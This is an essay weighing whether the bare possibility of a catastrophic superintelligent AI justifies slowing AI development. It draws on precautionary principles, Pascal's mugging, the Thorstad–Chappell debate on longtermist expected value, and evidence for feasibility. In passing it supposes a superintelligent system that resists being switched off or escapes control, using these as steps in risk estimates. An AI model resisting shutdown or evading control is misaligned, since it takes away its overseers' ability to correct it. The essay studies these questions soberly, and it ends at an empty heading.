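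Bare possibilities can be cited both for and against slowing AI. Slowing might forfeit a cure for a disease that kills millions, or a defence against an engineered pandemic. If only the cautious countries slow down, reckless ones might build the dangerous system instead. Humanity's survival could even depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early, as Good claimed in 1965. One possibility in favour of slowing is that researchers would use the extra years to learn how to control such a system.

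Scientific evaluation can sometimes rule out a possibility altogether. In 1969, some people feared "polywater", an alleged form of water that would grow by replacing ordinary water until none was left, ending life on Earth. Hansson recalls that its supposed properties made little chemical sense, and scientists soon showed that it did not exist. Some people also feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, might destroy the planet. A major reason to dismiss this fear was that particles from space constantly hit the Earth with the same or higher energies. Researchers who compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people found no difference in autism rates, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism by which vaccines could cause autism.

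Superintelligent AI has no equivalent of the particles from space, because nobody has observed such a system, harmful or harmless. Nor can anyone compare societies that have one with societies that don't. Researchers can still look for a mechanism by asking whether anyone has described credible steps from present systems to one that could destroy humanity, and whether experiments support those steps. They should ask the same about the cure, and also which disease it would treat and what AI would do that human scientists could not soon do themselves.

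Technical evidence enters the argument at this step. It could refute the possibility or show that it is more than a bare possibility. If it does neither, the argument goes on to the symmetry tests unchanged.

Hansson's test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite effect of the same action that is at least as plausible and urgent as the feared one. His example is the fear that insect-sized flying robots could carry out military attacks. Such robots, if people could build them, could also gather intelligence, which might prevent wars. A critic could reply that terrorists would use them too, and a defender could answer that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson does not settle this dispute. He values the test because it makes people examine their assumptions.

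Slowing AI might prevent extinction, but it might also hold back a cure or a defence that AI would have provided. An ordinary cure is not urgent enough to cancel out extinction. Slowing AI would probably only delay the cure, and although millions might die in the meantime, extinction would kill everyone. A defence against some other threat to all of humanity would be urgent enough, but only if that threat arose during the delay and AI could have stopped it. If there is no evidence about either the feared system or the defence, neither is more plausible than the other and they cancel out. The argument for slowing AI then fails, though this doesn't show that anyone should speed it up. If there is good evidence for one and none for the other, they no longer cancel out, and the result depends on the scientific evaluation.

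To apply the test of alternative causes, we look for an equally bad result that is at least as plausible if people *don't* take the action. Hansson applies it to the fear of a "nano divide" between those who have nanotechnology and those who don't. Any useful new technology could create such a divide, including whatever governments funded instead, so the fear is no special reason to stop nanotechnology. The argument for slowing AI fails this test if a slowdown in one country would just move the same work to another. It does better if the slowdown is worldwide and the danger is specific to AI. The worry that any powerful new technology might somehow destroy us is not specific to AI, because it applies equally to synthetic chemistry.

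Hansson's other example for this test is the hope that nanotechnology will make it cheap to remove salt from seawater. He says that without "a credible outline of a technological solution" this hope may be a reason to support science in general, but not nanotechnology in particular, because the solution might come from biotechnology or another field. The same should hold for fears. Without an outline of how a superintelligent AI would work, the fear of it may be a reason for care with computing research in general, but not with today's large language models in particular.

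Hansson names several signs that an uncertain consequence should be taken seriously: it is novel, it has no limits in space or time, and it interferes with complex systems in balance. Novelty matters because people can't look to past experience for reassurance. If a harm has no limits, nobody is left unaffected to help the victims or learn from the mistake. People who disturb a complex system, such as an ecosystem or an economy, may be unable to predict or reverse the effects.

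The feared AI system has all these features. Nothing like it has existed, software can spread across the world's networks, extinction is permanent, and people are already connecting AI to markets and public services. A delayed cure is a more familiar kind of loss, so this step favours slowing AI development. However, polywater would have done just as well on this step, since it was new, would have spread everywhere and would have destroyed every ecosystem. A serious possibility is worth investigating, but its seriousness cannot make up for a failed scientific evaluation.

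*Hypothetical Retrospection* (Hansson 2007) proposes that people imagine each way the future might go, look back from there, and ask whether their choice was acceptable given what they knew when they made it. A factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building may never need it, but he can still defend the decision because a fire was possible and the alarm would have saved lives. Regret is a poor test of a decision, since people can regret one that was right given what they knew. An investor may wish she had bought shares in a risky company that later boomed, while recognising that she was right to refuse.

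Ideally, people choose an option that they could defend however things turned out. If there is no such option, Hansson recommends considering each option in the situation where it would be hardest to defend, then choosing the one that would be least unacceptable. In symbols, if *f(a, v)* measures how unacceptable option *a* looks from future viewpoint *v*, people should choose the *a* for which the largest value of *f(a, v)* is smallest.

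Suppose that 0 means fully defensible and 10 means indefensible. Continuing at full speed is hardest to defend if a disaster follows, and slowing is hardest to defend if AI would have been safe and people died waiting for a cure. The following scores are invented:

| Choice and hardest case | If people had only a bare possibility | If people had strong evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue, and disaster follows | 3 | 9 |
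| Slow, and a cure comes too late | 6 | 3 |

When disaster is only a bare possibility, continuing has the lower score, because those responsible could say afterward that they had no more reason to expect it than many other imaginable catastrophes. With strong evidence they could not say this, and slowing has the lower score. Both columns contain the same two futures, so the scores differ only because of what people knew beforehand.

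A score above 3 needs a reason that would not apply equally to people who ignored polywater, even though 3 may seem far too lenient for a choice that ends in extinction. Cheaper precautions are easier to defend. Paying a few researchers to study the danger would waste little money if the danger turned out to be imaginary, so even weak evidence could justify it, much as a bare possibility justifies putting down the pistol.

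### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a more familiar answer to the same problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces it partly to cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link with lung disease and acted too late to prevent severe harm. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, if there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. A group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists from North America and Europe went further in the 1998 Wingspread statement. It calls for precautionary measures even if some causes and effects are not fully established, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead with a potentially harmful activity.

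The philosopher Neil Manson found three parts in every version of the precautionary principle: a harm, a state of knowledge about it, and a remedy. Under each version, people should apply the remedy if an activity threatens the stated kind of harm and they know enough about the threat. For superintelligent AI, the harm might be extinction and the remedy a slowdown, but it is harder to specify how much people must know about the threat before acting.

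If the bare possibility of a catastrophe were enough to require action, the same policy could be both required and forbidden. AI might destroy humanity, so governments would have to slow its development. But a slowdown might leave humanity defenceless against a pandemic, so governments would also be forbidden to slow it. Requiring more evidence before a threat counts would resolve the conflict if the evidence for one of these threats were better than for the other.

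The philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts the principle by starting from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why maximin itself needs restricting. One option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, because 6 is better than 5. But if the better circumstances have a probability of 0.99, the expected value is 6.99 for the first option and 14.9 for the second. Someone who follows maximin therefore gives up 7.91 in expected value to avoid a worst outcome that is only 1 lower.

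Gardiner therefore accepts maximin only when four conditions hold: people know little or nothing about the probabilities, they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, the options they reject have unacceptable outcomes, and the outcomes they consider are realistic. He thinks the principle fits climate change, where people disagree about whether the conditions hold rather than about the principle itself.

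Extinction caused by superintelligent AI clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, and many people would agree that nobody knows the probabilities. It is more doubtful that people care little about the possible gains, since someone with an incurable illness may care enormously about faster medical research. It is also unclear that slowing AI guarantees an acceptable minimum, because other disasters could still happen. Critics such as Floridi would object that the scenario fails the remaining condition, realism, because they regard the feared system as a fantasy.

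Gardiner's conditions make better sense if probabilities are vague rather than absent, because people who had no idea how likely an outcome was could not tell whether it was realistic. Someone might know that a danger is well worth considering without being able to say whether its probability is 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim to have captured people's intuitions about the main cases. It argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation capture them better, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. If this is right, Gardiner has described one kind of caution among several, though navigators also have to decide which hazards to plan for.

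### How credible must a threat be?

The ethicists John Weckert and James Moor applied the precautionary principle to nanotechnology but limited it to "credible" threats. The critic who called Nordmann's complaint about speculation a red herring objected that this limit makes the principle ignore some risks that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would count. That would be an odd result, because people usually prefer the principle for being more cautious than cost-benefit analysis.

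Suppose an accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing £10 billion of damage. The expected loss is £1 million, so a precaution that costs £100,000 and removes the risk is well worth buying. If "credible" meant a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, the principle would not cover the accident.

The objection is sound when a low probability rests on good evidence. But the 1 in 10,000 may be little more than a guess, because nobody has built the technology. Even careful estimates for existing technology can be badly wrong. Hansson (2016), in *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, notes that an influential 1975 report predicted one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. After about 15,000 reactor-years there had been ten, or one per 1,500. The best way to answer the critic is to call a threat "credible" when there is evidence for it, whether or not it is likely.

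The philosopher David Resnik's version comes close to this. He thinks people should take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts a threat as plausible only if scientific arguments support it. Those arguments may appeal to coherence, explanatory power, analogy, precedent, precision or simplicity. A threat can meet this standard even if people think it almost certainly won't happen. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is coherent and fairly simple, and it relies on an analogy with human designers. But such an explosion has no precedent, and Good did not say precisely how the first machine would work.

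None of these writers gives a numerical threshold. In *Argument-based tools to account for uncertainty in policy analysis and decision support*, Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn point out that officials often have good reason to act before scientists can supply probabilities, as with regional trends in extreme weather. For climate risks, people can instead ask whether scientists understand the mechanism, whether independent lines of evidence agree, how far experts agree, and whether anything similar has happened before. Superintelligent AI has no precedent, so the case for acting on that possibility has to rely more on the mechanism and on evidence from present systems.

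Even "plausible" is hard to apply to scenarios with several stages. Nordmann distinguishes judging what is plausible in the present world from judging what would be plausible in an imagined future world that is itself only more or less plausible. He calls the latter "plausibility squared". The claim that a superintelligent system would resist being switched off is of this kind, because it describes what would be likely in a world that already contained one. If someone gives a 1 in 5 chance that people will build such a system and a 1 in 2 chance that it would then resist, the chance of both is 1 in 10. A reader who finds the second claim convincing may forget how much depends on the first.

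People also need to decide what evidence would end a precaution. In 1974 biologists voluntarily put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. After a conference in February 1975 they resumed them with agreed safeguards. Rules on blood donation have been harder to change. In the early 1980s many countries permanently banned men who have sex with men from donating, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Hansson reports that better blood tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, yet in 2020 many countries still had one. Governments that slowed AI on weak evidence would need to say in advance which findings would let development speed up again.

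Some defenders of precaution require less evidence for action when the possible harm is worse, but they still set a minimum that applies however severe the harm. Without that minimum, anyone could justify a restriction by imagining a bad enough outcome. For example, the fear that 5G telephone masts will ruin the health of whole populations would be a reason to take them down, even though no credible science supports that fear.

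## Can very high stakes make up for weak evidence?

A minimum standard of evidence that applies however severe the harm conflicts with the usual way of calculating expected value. In that calculation, a terrible enough outcome can outweigh a certain loss even if it is extremely unlikely. For example, a government might have to choose between preventing an accident that will certainly kill 1,000 people and removing a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people now alive. The expected losses are:

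- accident: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 deaths
- disaster: 1/100,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000 deaths

On these figures, the government should remove the risk of the disaster, which has 80 times the expected loss, even though the disaster would almost certainly not happen if the government did nothing.

The numbers grow much larger if they include people who might live later. Longtermists hold, roughly, that the best thing people can do today is to benefit their far-future descendants. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a typical calculation, which the philosopher David Thorstad quotes in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). It starts from an estimate that the future could contain 10^52 happy people, and gives that estimate a 0.01 per cent chance of being right, so the expected number is 10^48. Lowering the risk of extinction by 1 part in 10^20 then adds 10^28 expected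 lives, more than a billion billion times the number of people alive today. Nobody could measure such a small change in risk, but on this calculation it matters more than anything anyone could do about present harms.

### Pascal's mugging

A story by Bostrom (2009) makes this reasoning look absurd. A mugger with no weapon stops the mathematician Blaise Pascal in an alley and asks for his wallet, promising to return the next day with twice the money. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. In a sequel, Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), Pascal tells a friend that he gave up his wallet for a promise of 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. If Pascal thought there was one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger would keep his word, the expected value of handing over the wallet was 1,000 happy days, which is worth more than the wallet. If he had thought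 the chance was a thousand times smaller, the mugger could have kept the expected value the same by promising a thousand times as many days.

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a huge reward later. The mugger offers no evidence that he will deliver, and makes up for this by promising a larger reward, which he can do easily. Anyone who wants to slow AI development only because the stakes are so high has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't mean Pascal should hand over his wallet.

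One explanation is that larger promises are less believable. If Pascal thinks that a promise a thousand times larger is at least a thousand times less likely to be kept, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. This seems right, but it means that nobody can choose a modest-looking probability, such as 1 per cent, before knowing the stakes and then multiply the two. The probability has to be estimated for the particular claim, including the size of the stakes it describes.

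*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2020) describes a mugger who is harder to dismiss. He cites research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential, and realistic, though tiny, credences about how everyday actions could affect the future. He doesn't claim magical powers, so his victim cannot simply call him a liar. If giving him £10 had one chance in 10^30 of securing a future with 10^52 people, the gift would be worth 10^22 expected lives. Few people would hand over the money, and even fewer would think they had a duty to.

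### How much is it worth to postpone extinction?

Thorstad had earlier argued that the figures for future lives are often far too high, even for someone who accepts expected value. His paper *High risk, low reward* begins with a model in which every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

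The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent per century.

Now suppose people can reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without affecting later centuries. This raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the future, which comes to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on the level of risk. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but humanity will probably not last long afterwards, and these effects cancel exactly. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of the value of a century, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent.

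A tenth of a century of human life is still a great deal, but not so much that every tiny reduction in risk outweighs everything else. In Thorstad's example, reducing the risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and lifting several people out of poverty may be better.

To get astronomical values while believing that present risk is high, people usually need what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. This says that the risk is high now and will remain so for several centuries, but will then fall to a low level if humanity survives. He associates the idea with the astronomer Carl Sagan. The following figures from his paper show the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, in centuries of human life, if the risk is 20 per cent per century during the dangerous period:

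| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing the risk is very valuable only if the dangerous period is short and almost no risk remains afterwards. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day for a weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first has a 64 per cent chance of reaching Monday and should do a lot to improve that chance. The second has almost no chance of surviving the year and would do better to enjoy the time left.

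Thorstad considers three reasons for expecting the danger to pass and finds all of them inconclusive. Humanity might become wiser, but the writers who hope for this do not explain how wisdom would reduce the risk by a factor of thousands. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts. But the model assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, and it treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people worried about extinction blame new technology. Finally, people might settle other planets, which would protect them from asteroids but probably not from a hostile AI system in the next few centuries.

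He leaves out a fourth reason, that AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage the other risks. He says this raises too many questions about AI for one paper. It is a large gap when the topic is superintelligent AI, because a system powerful enough to destroy humanity might also be able to protect it if people could control the system.

### Is a 1 per cent chance enough?

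Thorstad's paper calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". In *Rule high stakes in, not out* (October 2025), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objects that Thorstad asked the wrong question. He argues that it hardly matters if the hypothesis is probably false, because even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation.

Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that the danger will last 50 centuries, in which case Thorstad's figures make removing a tenth of this century's risk worth 0.1 centuries. She gives the remaining 1 per cent to the most favourable case in his table, where it is worth 160 centuries. Her expected value is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 160, or about 1.7 centuries, which is 17 times what she would get using only the model she believes. But 1.7 centuries is not an astronomical value, and whether a 1 per cent chance is enough to produce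 one depends on how high the stakes are in the unlikely case.

Chappell also draws on a 2010 paper by Toby Ord and others about arguments for very small probabilities. An argument may conclude that a disaster has a 1 in a billion chance. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is mistaken, and a 1 in 100 chance of the disaster if it is, the possibility of a mistake adds 1 in 100,000 to the disaster's probability, which is 10,000 times the argument's own figure. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have shown that a disaster from superintelligent AI is almost impossible. But this reasoning doesn't establish how likely the disaster would be if the argument were mistaken, so that estimate has to come from somewhere else.

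Chappell allows two exceptions. An opposite possibility can cancel out a high-stakes one, and people may give a claim "vanishingly low credence" if they sincerely think it deserves no more. He uses the second exception to dismiss Pascal's mugger.

Thorstad replied in December 2025. He had argued that claims such as the time of perils hypothesis are implausible to begin with and that nobody has given enough evidence for them. He uses the term "nontrivial probability gambit" for leaving both criticisms unanswered, giving the claim a probability such as 1 per cent anyway, and pointing out that this is enough. He makes three main objections.

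The first is that anyone can invent endless rival scenarios. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because there is some chance of an infinite reward. But there might instead be a god who sends believers to hell. Thorstad adds his own examples, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. The sensible response is to argue that this scenario is implausible, not to invent a more cheerful future to balance it. Thorstad wants longtermists to argue in the same way about how likely their own scenarios are.

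Thorstad's next objection is that strong claims about the future start with very low probabilities. The probabilities of mutually exclusive scenarios can't add up to more than 1, so at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1 per cent each, however many people imagine. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that produce the highest values also combine several claims. Existential risk must be very high now, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent this century. It must then fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries and stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad thinks it is not obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1 per cent, or 10^-5, or even 10^-15.

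A comment on Chappell's post suggests that a vast future may not need such a sudden drop. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1/2 in the second century, 1/3 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving *N* centuries is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (*N* − 1)/*N*, which equals 1/*N*. The expected number of centuries is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit, but very slowly. After a million centuries the sum is only about 14, so the infinite total depends on futures so remote that there is little reason to trust the formula. The total would grow faster if each century were worth much more than the one before, but that would be another strong assumption.

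The last objection is that people make the same allowance repeatedly. If an argument depends on three independent claims and each has a probability of 1 per cent, the chance that all three are true is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Thorstad thinks longtermists might be able to afford one such allowance, but probably not a dozen. A dozen would multiply the value by 10^-24, which would reduce the 10^28 extra lives in Bentham's Bulldog's calculation to 10,000. Longtermists also make the allowance for philosophical claims, such as the claim that people should follow expected value even when the probabilities are tiny. Some argue too that the stakes are high enough to override most other duties. Thorstad points out that this requires work on the far future to be *much* better than the alternatives, so it leaves even less room for repeated allowances.

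Multiplying in this way is correct only when the conclusion needs every claim and the claims are independent. Suppose someone gives a 1 per cent chance that people will build a superintelligent system, a 50 per cent chance that it would then escape control, and a 50 per cent chance that everyone would die if it did. The combined chance is 0.25 per cent, far more than one in a million, because the later steps are fairly likely once the first has happened. If any one of several routes would be enough to cause a disaster, their chances roughly add up instead. Three independent routes with a 1 per cent chance each give an overall chance of almost 3 per cent.

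Chappell replied beneath Thorstad's post that he had been explaining how expected value works. His figures were illustrations for readers who already found them reasonable, not an attempt to persuade anyone who thought the true probability was negligible. He had already made an exception for opposite scenarios that cancel out, and he did not think the time of carols was "remotely as credible" as the time of perils.

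Chappell is right that "probably false" and "inconclusive" cannot show that the expected stakes are low, since both are compatible with a probability of 1 per cent or even 20 per cent. He is also right that the invented rivals are weaker, because most people want humanity to survive and some are working to reduce the dangers, while nobody is trying to bring about universal carol-singing. But he says that the time of perils hypothesis "can (and should)" influence people's judgements of expected value. That is true only if the hypothesis deserves more than a negligible probability, and his post gives little evidence that it does. Thorstad's objections do not establish a negligible probability either. They show that the probability needs support, and so does a very low figure used to dismiss the danger.

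### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some philosophers would answer Pascal's mugger by changing the rule for making decisions. They want to avoid fanaticism, the view that any chance, however tiny, of a good enough outcome is better than a guaranteed modest benefit.

The idea of ignoring tiny probabilities comes from a gambling puzzle described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, winning $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected value (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, 1/8 × $8), so the total is infinite. Yet the player has a 3 in 4 chance of winning no more than $4, and it seems absurd to pay millions to play. According to Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that very small probabilities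 be treated as zero.

The philosopher Bradley Monton revived this proposal and named it after Bernoulli. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton argues that people who always maximise expected utility will, in some situations, have a high probability of needlessly ending up "poor and on death's door". He concludes that people should discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever is at stake. Thorstad calls this paper a defence of fanaticism in his post, which must be a slip, because Monton argues against fanaticism.

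Published thresholds for ignoring small probabilities differ enormously. Thorstad reports that the Marquis de Condorcet recommended ignoring probabilities of around 1 in 100,000 and Émile Borel 1 in a million, while Monton's threshold is 1 in 2 quadrillion, 20 billion times lower than Condorcet's. If an argument depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 1 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 1 in a million. That is below Condorcet's threshold, equal to Borel's and far above Monton's. A 1 per cent risk of extinction is above all three thresholds.

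The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, think that longtermism can survive any plausible threshold. People run a 1 in a million risk of dying when they cycle 35 miles or drive 500 miles, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. They argue that society's chance of affecting the far future is well above 1 in a million. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on an effective altruism forum, accepts that helmets and seat belts are reasonable but denies that people must therefore make any sacrifice, however large, for a 1 in a million chance of an enormous benefit. This is a good objection because wearing a seat belt requires almost no sacrifice.

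The main difficulty for any threshold is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely people describe it. Suppose a lottery has ten million tickets, and every ticket wins a different prize. Each prize has a 1 in 10 million chance, so someone using Borel's threshold would ignore all of them and conclude that a ticket is worthless, although it is certain to win something. They could ignore a 10 per cent chance of a disaster from AI in the same way, if it were divided into a million detailed stories that each had a 1 in 10 million chance. Defenders of a threshold therefore need a rule for grouping outcomes before they apply the threshold, and it is hard to find a rule that is not arbitrary and does not bring back the fanatical conclusions.

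Actions raise the same question. A single donation may have too small a chance of preventing a catastrophe to pass a threshold, even though all the donations together have a chance that nobody would ignore. It seems odd for a donor to count her gift as worthless for that reason, but if she may always group her action with other people's, almost any action could pass. Abandoning expected value also means giving up what the introductory essay *Expected Value Fanaticism* describes as the standard rule for decisions under risk. Thresholds may still be a useful defence against Pascal's mugging, but they help little when estimates of a danger's probability range from negligible to several per cent.

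### Counting only people who are alive now

Most of these difficulties come from multiplying tiny probabilities by vast future populations. A simpler argument leaves future people out. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a superintelligent system will kill all eight billion people now alive, the expected loss is

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 million deaths.

This argument does not need the time of perils hypothesis, because it would hold even if some other disaster ended humanity a few centuries later. Thorstad says the paper's arguments do little to challenge efforts that are worthwhile because they benefit people alive today.

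With the number of people fixed at eight billion, nobody can make up for weak evidence by naming a larger population. The result then depends on the probability:

| Chance that everyone now alive dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 |

If the chance of disaster from superintelligent AI is 1 in 100, it is one of the world's most serious problems by any ordinary standard, but at 1 in a billion it would matter less than the danger at many local road junctions.

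Even when the expected loss from a disaster is large, how much people should spend on preventing it depends partly on how much difference the spending would make. If the risk is 1 per cent and a $1 billion programme removes a thousandth of it, the programme has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting the disaster. Greaves and MacAskill suggest the same figure as a lower bound on a plausible credence that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. If that catastrophe would kill everyone, the programme saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. This would be good value, but a charity that could save lives for $5,000 each would be better. If the true chance were 1 in 10 million, the programme would save 800 lives in expectation, at $1.25 million each, and many ways of helping people today would be better value.

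The dispute is then about whether 1 per cent is warranted, for which system, and over what period. Someone who defends that figure needs evidence that people could build the system and would fail to control it, while someone who prefers a much lower figure needs a reason to think at least one of those steps is extremely unlikely.

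## What would show that a feared AI system could be built?

Floridi (2015), in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, grants that "true AI", a machine that really thinks, involves no contradiction, but finds it implausible because "we have no idea how we may begin to engineer it", partly because we lack an understanding of how human intelligence works. He concludes that any concern about superintelligence is laughable. Mere possibility is not a reason to act, just as the possibility of inheriting $10 million from an unknown relative is not a reason to start spending the money.

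Floridi is right to ask how people could build the feared system, but he asks about a machine that can think. A system would count as superintelligent if it performed well enough, whether or not it could think. In the same essay, Floridi says that ordinary computers, though "no cleverer than a toaster", outperform people at more and more tasks. If machines can overtake people at chess and route-finding without understanding anything, ignorance about the brain may not stop them from overtaking people at other tasks. A critic can fairly ask for evidence that people could build a system that performs well enough to count as superintelligent.

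Critics can demand a blueprint detailed enough for a competent team to build the system. A weaker demand is for a development pathway, with some support for each step and a list of what is still missing.

Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, helps to make the weak demand more precise by distinguishing unsolved problems that people can rationally expect to solve from those they can't. In 2015 the best Tesla travelled 435 kilometres on one charge. Perhaps nobody yet knew how to make a battery that would last for 600, but engineers knew roughly how to find out, by continuing the work they were already doing. (By 2020 Tesla was selling a car with an official range of about 650 kilometres.) Fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the past, by contrast, may break no law of physics, but no existing technology points towards time travel, so it would be odd to start preparing for the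 animal's arrival.

Agar used the distinction to argue that people should expect progress in AI to solve the control problem. He did not doubt that AI research would eventually produce human-level systems. But if present trends justify expecting a solution to the control problem, they may also justify expecting the system that creates the problem.

### Would a blueprint come too late?

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that anyone who waits until they can see how to build AGI will wait too long. He says a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, and cites a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students reacted 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when seated with two actors who pretended not to care. He expects no such alarm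 for AGI, because people will always be able to argue about whether a given advance is a sign that it is coming.

Yudkowsky's evidence comes from history. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. If even the people who did the work failed to foresee it, an outsider's ignorance of how to build a technology is little evidence of how far off it is. Yudkowsky thinks leading AI researchers overlook this when they call AGI distant because they don't know how to build it with today's tools.

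A reader's comment beneath the essay shows how such forecasts can be sensible and still give no warning. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect before every roll, including the last, to need 20 more. Likewise, people who see a 2 per cent chance of the decisive breakthrough each year should forecast a fifty-year wait every year, even in the year before it happens.

This is a good argument against the strong demand, since a warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. It does not show that AGI is near. Yudkowsky chose examples of inventions that were eventually built, and he admits that people also said "fifty years" when the invention really was fifty years away. Fermi also did not ignore the possibility of success, since he gave it a 10 per cent chance.

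Dropping the demand altogether would be worse. Another reader pointed out that the space industry has no alarm for alien invasions, because nobody can be sure that aliens exist until the first spaceship appears. If ignorance of how something could happen never counted against it, people would have to prepare for the aliens, the time machine and polywater as well. Yudkowsky also uses an alien example, which he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If people knew that aliens would land in thirty years, they would start preparing now. The people in this example have evidence that the ship is coming, because they have received radio signals and seen it through telescopes, even though they have no blueprint of it.

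### From an example in nature to a prototype

The weakest kind of evidence for a pathway is an example in nature, because it leaves the most to guesswork. Human brains show that ordinary matter can think. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, accepts this and adds that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Motorcycles go faster than cheetahs, though someone who saw a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could. Still, brains don't show that people can build anything comparable, and nature offers no example of a superintelligence.

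Working components are better evidence because people have actually built them, but they may not lead to the feared system. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared some claims of progress in AI to saying that a man climbing a tree is getting closer to the moon. But a missing component can also make a system look further away than it is. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagines a machine that needs three abilities to match a human and acquires them one at a time. The first two keep improving while it lacks the third, so when it finally has all three, it is probably far better than people at the first two.

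A measured trend adds a rate of progress. Floridi warns against relying on one by retelling a joke from *The Economist*. Turkeys grew from an average of 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds, so at this rate they will be as big as people in 150 years and will dwarf the planet within 6,000. Real growth often follows an S-shaped curve such as

*x*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))),

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate and *m* is the time at which *x* reaches half of *L*. Long before *m*, this is almost the same as *L*e^(−*km*) × e^(*kt*), which is exponential growth. Early measurements therefore reveal *k* and the product *L*e^(−*km*), but not *L* itself. A ceiling ten times higher, with a later midpoint, would fit them equally well. To judge how far a trend will go, people have to know what drives it and how long that can continue.

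A proposed route to building the system is stronger evidence when it specifies how much of each ingredient people would need and which problems they still have to solve. Others can then check the numbers, and a failed experiment at one step counts against the whole route. The list of problems will still omit any that nobody has thought of.

A weak prototype would not settle whether a feared AI system could be built. The first nuclear reactor, which produced half a watt in December 1942, proved that a chain reaction was possible but not that anyone could make a bomb. Similarly, a weak prototype of a superintelligent system might not behave as a stronger one would, and a prototype strong enough to settle the question would already be the system people feared.

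### Atomic energy and the burning atmosphere

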